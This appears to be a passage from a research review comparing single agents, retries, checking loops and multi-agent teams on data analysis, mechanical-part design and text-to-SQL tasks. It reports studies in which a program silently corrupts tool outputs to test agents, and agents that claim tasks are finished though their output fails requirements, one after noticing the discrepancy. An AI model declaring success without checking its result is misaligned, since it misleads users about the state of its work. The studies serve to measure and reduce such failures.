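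Researchers can match two methods by tokens, money, time or number of attempts, but methods matched on one measure may differ on another. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of a small model debated for three rounds, which took 15 calls. Because the copies also read each other's messages, the debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. To show that a workflow helps, researchers need to give the simpler method at least as much computing as the workflow. They don't need an exact match if the simpler method does better with less.

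The experiment also included a placebo debate, in which agents received messages about unrelated questions. On difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 56.7% with the real debate and 55.0% with the placebo. The content of the messages seems to have mattered little, at least with this model.

### Wrong tool outputs and a plain retry

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests whether agents notice when a tool runs normally but returns a wrong result. In one task, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. A program placed between the tool and the agent attaches the right amount to the wrong store. The source table is unchanged, so the agent can find the error by reading the rows.

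Each task had a clean version and a corrupted one. GPT-5.4-mini was tested on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks. Its success rate was 92–99% with clean outputs and 59–67% with corrupted ones. When the corruption reached the agent, the agent gave the corrupted answer without any check or warning in 27–53% of runs, depending on the framework.

The researchers then compared four methods using Claude Haiku 4.5. The program corrupted one output per task.

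| Method | Success with corruption | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 89% | 17 s |
| Two separate runs, keeping the second answer | 100% | 36 s |
| A second run that checks the first answer | 90% | 34 s |
| The same, with a checklist in both runs | 97% | 40 s |

The plain retry did best. Without it as a comparison, the improvement from 89% to 97% would have looked like a benefit of the checklist. The three longer methods had the same limits on steps and output length, but how many tokens each one actually used is unknown.

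The low score for checking without a checklist is partly due to the automatic scoring. The automatic scorer gave this method 80% on the corrupted tasks, but two people who graded a sample of the runs judged it right on all 20. Their grades confirmed that the retry was better than one run (100% against 80%), but not that it was better than checking.

The retry probably worked because the tool usually returned correct results the second time. To test this, Tao and Yin used 24 questions about three public tables, on penguins, cars and bike rentals. For each question, the agent began with a corrupted result and a wrong answer. It then either started again or reviewed its work, and received a new result that was either correct or corrupted. They ran each combination twice per question.

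| New result | Right after a retry | Right after a review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Corrupted again | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Even with the second corrupted result, the agents could have found the right answer by reading the raw rows, or by dividing a sum by a count to check an average. No agent did so successfully in any of the 96 runs. In a separate test where the program could corrupt results repeatedly, 101 of 1,572 runs ended with the agent giving a corrupted answer after checking it. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data.

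For the orders table, a comparable fault would be a tool that swaps the quarter labels and returns 192 for Q1 and 160 for Q2. The agent would report a 17% fall, and rerunning the query would probably fix it. But the duplicate B2 row is in the table itself, so every rerun will return it. Retrying is likely to help less with misread data than it did in this study, which inserted faults into the outputs of small, mostly invented tables.

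### Measuring before claiming success

Rerunning a task is less useful if the agent can declare success without looking at the result. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) studied this in *Done Is Not Correct*, using agents that write code to build mechanical parts. They gave four models 13 specifications, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and ran each model three times on each specification, for 156 attempts per method. They defined a silent failure as a valid part that the agent declared finished but that failed at least one requirement.

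The study compared three methods:

- A single answer, with no measurements.
- A loop in which a program builds the part and returns its measurements, such as its volume and the position of each hole. The agent can revise the code, but the program rejects a claim of success until the agent has seen measurements of its final version.
- A team of a planner, a coder and a checker, all using the same model. The checker sees the measurements and decides whether the part is finished.

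The measurements did not include the targets or a verdict, so the agent or the checker had to compare them with the specification. Some of the counts here are calculated from the published rates.

| Outcome | Single answer | Loop | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed finished, right | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Claimed finished, silently wrong | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Claimed finished, no valid part | 33 | 0 | 0 |
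| Not claimed finished | 3 | 30 | 67 |

The team had slightly fewer silent failures than the loop, but it delivered 36 fewer correct parts than the loop and 13 fewer than the single answer. It withheld 11 correct parts, and in 53 attempts it never produced a valid one.

Agents in the loop could claim success only for code that the program had measured, and Rodrigues and colleagues credit this rule more than the chance to revise. When they ran the loop again with the same measurements but without the rule, silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and the share of success claims that were right fell from 96% to 68%. The overall success rate fell from 78% to 64%, the same as for a single answer. So in this experiment, measurements and revision raised the success rate only when the agent had to look at the final result.

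The difference between 5 and 14 silent failures could be due to chance (p = 0.056), though the difference in the accuracy of claims is much clearer. Half of the runs without the rule also took place three months later, and one model ran through a different service. The rule may help partly by keeping agents working, so its effect isn't completely separate from that of iteration.

The study also had no control that used the same number of tokens for several unmeasured attempts. The loop used about 4.6 times as many tokens as a single answer, and the team used about 5.4 times as many.

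These results may not carry over to open-ended data analysis, because a mechanical part can be checked against its requirements by measuring it. If a hole should be 30 mm deep and the program reports 15 mm, the part is wrong. One agent noticed this discrepancy and still declared the part finished. In the orders example, the same rule would make the agent look at the output of its final query, but it couldn't tell from a result of 32% that there was an error. To get useful feedback, it would need a test written for this data, such as the comparison of row and order counts.

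A specification could also be ambiguous even when the measurements were exact. The description of an L-shaped bracket had two reasonable readings, and this one task produced 13 of the 31 silent failures. Without it, the silent failures out of 144 were 16 for the single answer and 2 and 0 for the two checked methods, so both checked methods kept their advantage. The scoring also needed correcting, and 18 of 519 earlier verdicts changed from pass to fail when the researchers made their tests stricter. An open-ended analysis usually has no comparable set of exact tests to tighten.

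### When revision adds errors

In the loop, an agent had measurements to guide its changes. A reviewer with weaker evidence may change answers that were right. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates the effect of revision into four rates. As before, e is the original error rate, d the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Let q be the share of flagged wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. The error rate after revision is then

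$$e' = e(1 - dq) + (1-e)fs$$

Suppose a check catches 70% of errors and revision fixes half of those. The check also flags 5% of correct answers, and revision makes half of those wrong. The table applies these rates to 10,000 answers.

| | 20% wrong at first | 2% wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 700 | 70 |
| Right answers spoiled | 200 | 245 |
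| Wrong answers afterwards | 1,500 (15%) | 375 (3.75%) |

The same check reduces errors by a quarter for the weaker model and nearly doubles them for the stronger one. With these rates, the check helps only if more than 6.7% of the original answers are wrong. Repeating the check moves the error rate toward 6.7%, whether it starts above or below that level, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows for any process with constant rates of correction and damage. An error rate of 2% would rise to 3.75%, 4.8% and then 5.5% over three rounds.

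A team can avoid this damage by using the check to withhold answers instead of rewriting them. In the 2% case, the check would withhold 630 answers, 490 of them right, and only 0.6% of the remaining answers would be wrong. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) similarly separates whether a critic can improve a query from whether the final query should be trusted.

The results of *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science problems, fit this calculation. When five models reviewed their own answers, they improved 233 and made 342 worse. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified an error that did not exist. Accuracy fell more on easy questions (2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%), as one would expect if the models had initially answered more of the easy questions correctly and so had more right answers to change.

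Revision can also have little effect because the check rarely finds the errors. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports that a checking loop increased the number of spreadsheet tasks solved by a net six out of 400, or 1.5 percentage points. By the paper's estimate, better detection could add up to 8 more percentage points, and better repair at most half a point.

### Database questions at known cost

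A query's failure to run is a very reliable sign that it needs revision. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, tested how much acting on this sign improves accuracy on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. When a query failed, the model received the error message and had up to two chances to repair it. For the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama models, repairs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points and used 1.1 to 1.5 times as many tokens.

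This kind of repair can't spoil a right answer, because a query that doesn't run is already wrong, but it can't fix a silent error either. A majority vote over five queries could in principle fix one, but for the one model tested it changed accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points while using five times the tokens. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because rerunning the same prompt changed whether the answer was right for up to 3.7% of questions.

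A larger model's first answers were more accurate than a smaller model's repaired answers. Qwen2.5-Coder answered 42.6% of the questions correctly with 7 billion parameters and 52.0% with 14 billion. Even the largest gain from repair would have left the smaller model below 47%. However, the two models didn't use equal computing, since the larger one needs more for each token.

A much stronger model gave a similar result. Memon and colleagues built a system in which a small specialized model answers some questions and passes the rest to Claude Opus 5.5 along with its candidate queries. In one version, the combined system answered 84.2% of questions correctly, compared with 86.5% for Opus alone. It also cost 18.3% more, partly because the candidates added to Opus's input. Opus could test queries before answering, so its score is for a single agent making more than one pass.

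A better first attempt can sometimes replace a check. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, letting Claude Opus 4.6 correct its queries raised its score for returning the right rows from 0.84 to 0.94. Writing the query step by step gave 0.94 without correction, and combining the two methods gave 0.97.

Training a model for the task can have the same effect. *Replacing Multi-Step Assembly of Data Preparation Pipelines with One-Step LLM Pipeline Generation* (2026) trained two small models to plan all of a table's preparation at once. The models answered questions more accurately than multi-step agents, at lower cost and with less delay. The training may explain this result better than the number of steps does. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) also replaced an elaborate workflow with training,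 but it reached human-level accuracy by voting over 16 candidate queries, not by relying on a single answer.

### Broader analysis tasks

Additional agents have a clearer advantage when an analysis requires searching many sources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same models, tools and maximum total number of steps. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% on average, and a team with a coordinator that directed the other agents and checked their work scored 63.1%.

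Most of that gain did not require checking. A team whose members worked separately, with their results merged but not compared, scored about 55%. Team members could search news and company filings in parallel, while a single agent tended to run out of steps before searching widely enough. The step limit didn't equalize the total computation, because teams also had to exchange messages.

On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent scored 56.8% and every type of team did worse, at 17–35%. Across six benchmarks, Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide, since on office tasks where a single agent scored 63%, teams whose members debated without a coordinator did slightly better, at 66%, though the other types of team did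 not. The models date from 2025, and a current single agent would probably score above 45% on more tasks.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams of agents on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent playing every role in a workflow in turn generally matched the multi-agent version and cost less. Neither paper tested data analysis, but both suggest that dividing work into useful steps doesn't require several agents.

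Some workflows get better results with fewer resources. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran GPT-4.1 on 165 tasks that involved searching, reading files and using tools.

| System | Right | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 37.6% | 460,000 |
| Jarvis, a fixed workflow | 46.7% | 332,000 |
| EvoAgent, an evolving team | 36.4% | 1,574,000 |

Jarvis solved 15 more tasks than the single agent and used fewer tokens, so extra computing can't explain its lead. Each system ran only once, though, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the workflow helped.

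A workflow can also score higher by finishing more tasks. In *ST-Bench* (2026), which tests scientific data analysis, a single GPT-5 agent scored 11 out of 100, and nine of ten multi-agent workflows scored higher, up to 32. But when the output was realistic enough to evaluate, the best workflows met about the same share of scientific targets as the single agent. They mainly produced usable output more often, which is useful but doesn't mean a workflow's finished analysis is more likely to be right.

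*GRACE* (2026) is closer to the orders example because it uses questions with definite answers about a supplied table. Its agents work in parallel, and a loop then retries answers that look faulty. The loop corrected 53% of the initially wrong answers. But the full system used more computing than the baseline, and the paper states that the results do not establish an advantage over repeated sampling with the same amount of computing.

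The type of check can matter more than the amount spent on it. *VeriHarness* (2026) compared ways of choosing among several attempts at long tasks. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, its own verifier cost $1.44 per task, a tenth as much as another model-based verifier, and produced twice that verifier's gain over a single attempt. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Chain-of-Verification without outside data took four calls per answer and did not improve accuracy. Looking up data only when a check flagged a possible error cost 1.75 times as much as a single answer, compared with eight times for generating eight answers and choosing the best.
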